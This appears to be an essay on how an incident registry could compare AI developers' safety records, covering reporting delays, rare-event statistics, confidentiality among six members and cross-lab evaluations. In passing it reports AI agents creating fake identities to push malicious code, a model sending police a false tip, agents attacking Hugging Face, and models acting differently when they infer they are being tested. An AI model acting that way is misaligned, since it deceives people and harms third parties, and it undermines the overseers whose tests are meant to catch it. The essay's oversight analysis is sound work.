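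Developers also notice incidents at different speeds. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. If a registry compares developers the day after a quarter ends, those that are slow to notice incidents will have unfairly good records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows a method from the study of epidemics. It estimates how long reports usually take to arrive and uses that to predict how many recent incidents nobody has yet reported. It also uses Google search data to allow for surges in public attention. The approach could work well for common chatbot problems, but a handful of serious incidents would give a poor estimate of each developer's typical delay. A registry could instead wait six months before comparing developers, but this would delay the lessons by the same amount.

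### When incidents are rare

Suppose a registry solves all these problems and finds that a developer had no serious incidents in 2 million sessions. Its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per million. At that rate one would expect three incidents, and the chance of seeing none would be

*e*<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 0.05.

The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore 1.5 incidents per million sessions. A rival developer with two incidents in the same number of sessions has an observed rate of 1 per million, and could still be safer.

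Now compare a developer that had 3 incidents in a million sessions with one that had 6. If they were equally safe, each of the nine incidents would have been equally likely to happen at either company, like nine tosses of a coin. A split at least as uneven as 3 to 6 has a probability of

260 / 512 ≈ 0.51.

Two equally safe developers would differ by this much about half the time. If one had twice the rate of the other, researchers would need about 8 million sessions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

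Even this assumes that incidents happen independently. If the six incidents all came from one faulty setting that the developer copied to several products, they are closer to a single failure. A registry should record shared causes, but developers may discover them only after a long investigation.

Members could combine several years of data, although the result would mostly describe old models. Counting a more common type of event would be a better way to compare developers. If harmless permission breaches occur 300 times per million sessions at one developer and 600 at another, about 80,000 sessions from each would be enough to detect the difference. However, a developer could reduce the number of times its agents open the wrong folder without making them any less likely to attack another company. There is also more room for disagreement about what counts as a more common event, and the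 larger numbers would not help if each developer applied its own definition.

### Confidentiality with six members

A confidential registry usually protects its members by publishing only totals or averages. With six members, this may not be enough. Suppose the registry reports 9 incidents involving agents that make payments, and only two members offer such agents. If one member submitted 3 of them, it can subtract its own figure and learn that the other submitted 6. Publishing the average of 4.5 doesn't help, because the member can double it. Leaving out the category may not help either. If the registry publishes an overall total of 50 and the other categories add up to 41, the missing figure is 9.

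The operator could publish a figure only when at least three members contribute to it. With exactly three, each could calculate only the sum of the other two members' figures, though two of them could still share their figures to work out the third's. If the operator required four contributors, it could publish nothing about a product that only half the members sell. It could merge such products into broader categories, but a developer would know less about what to fix if it learned only that it had too many incidents with "business agents", and not that the problem was with payments.

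Another method is to add a random number to each published total. If the operator adds a whole number between −3 and 3, and the published total is still 9, the member in the example can infer only that its rival had between 3 and 9 incidents. This protects the rival, but the member can't tell whether the rival had the same number of incidents or three times as many. When totals are this small, adding enough noise to protect confidentiality also removes most of the comparison's value.

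Cryptography can let members add up their figures without showing them to the operator, but everyone still sees the total, so members can subtract their own figures from it to learn about the others'. Publishing counts beside rates also reveals usage. A developer with 6 incidents and a rate of 3 per million sessions must have run 2 million sessions, and that number would be useful to its competitors.

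The operator could instead tell each member privately whether its rate was clearly higher than, clearly lower than or indistinguishable from everyone else's. This would reveal much less, but most members would probably learn only that their rate was indistinguishable. Six developers might more realistically share their figures with one another and promise to keep them secret only from outsiders, much as INPO shares its ratings among nuclear companies. This would require audits, because members would have more reason to hide incidents.

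### Comparisons that already exist

The simplest way to avoid many of these problems is to give different developers' models the same test. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which looked for excessive flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. OpenAI (2025) published its own findings the same day. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that models that reason before answering resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were more open to misuse.

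Each set of tests had one tester, one set of definitions and a known number of attempts. But ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* notes that the companies relaxed some safeguards to see the models' worst tendencies, and that the conditions were not meant to recreate real use. A model that behaves badly in such a test may cause few incidents once filters and human approvers are in place. The exchange is therefore weak evidence about which company's customers are safer, though it is good evidence that rivals can examine each other's models and publish the results.

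The UK AI Security Institute's tests came closer to real conditions because it deliberately gave the agents internet access. In one case, agents created fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs across both developers' models. That rate is high enough for a fairly small test to measure, though the 95% confidence interval still runs from roughly 4% to 15%. The figure applies to the tasks the institute chose and can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave for ordinary customers.

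An AI registry could run a standard set of tests on every member's models each month. This would avoid collecting customers' data or guessing at denominators. But developers might train their models to pass, and some models behave differently when they infer that they are being tested. The operator would need to keep changing the tests, which would make results harder to compare from month to month.

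In the best-known public ranking of developers, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded companies on areas such as risk assessment, technical research and governance, rather than comparing their safety data. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Their numerical scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, respectively, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use. Fortune (2025) reported that reviewers for the previous edition relied on public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies.

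Developers can earn higher grades on the index for having good policies and for explaining them well. OpenAI led the risk assessment category because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The grades came out days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack is a reason not to treat the grades as a substitute for incident rates. It doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, since a company can assess risks better than its competitors and still have a serious incident.

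Databases of public incidents are also a poor basis for ranking developers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues publicly disclosed failures of AI agents and warns that its counts can't be used to estimate how often failures occur or how risky each company is. Its largest source is one independent research site. Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in the registry, so a developer that published nothing could look very safe.

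Developers' own statistics are useful mainly for following one company over time. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. For the first half of 2025, it reported 690,000 bans, a fall of 37%. The fall might mean that fewer people were misusing its models, that it had become worse at detecting misuse, or that it was banning fewer innocent users. Appeals barely changed, from 36,000 to 35,000, so they rose from about 3% of bans to 5%. That rise is also hard to interpret, because appealing may have become easier.

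Incident rates would be more informative than counts of bans, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions that AI providers' disclosures show falling rates per unit of use. A falling rate at one company could reflect a real improvement if the company kept its definitions and monitoring the same and its customers did not switch to safer tasks. Its rate would be comparable with another company's only if both used the same definitions and monitoring. Developers could make their existing figures much more useful by publishing with each rate what they counted, what they divided it by and what share of activity they reviewed.
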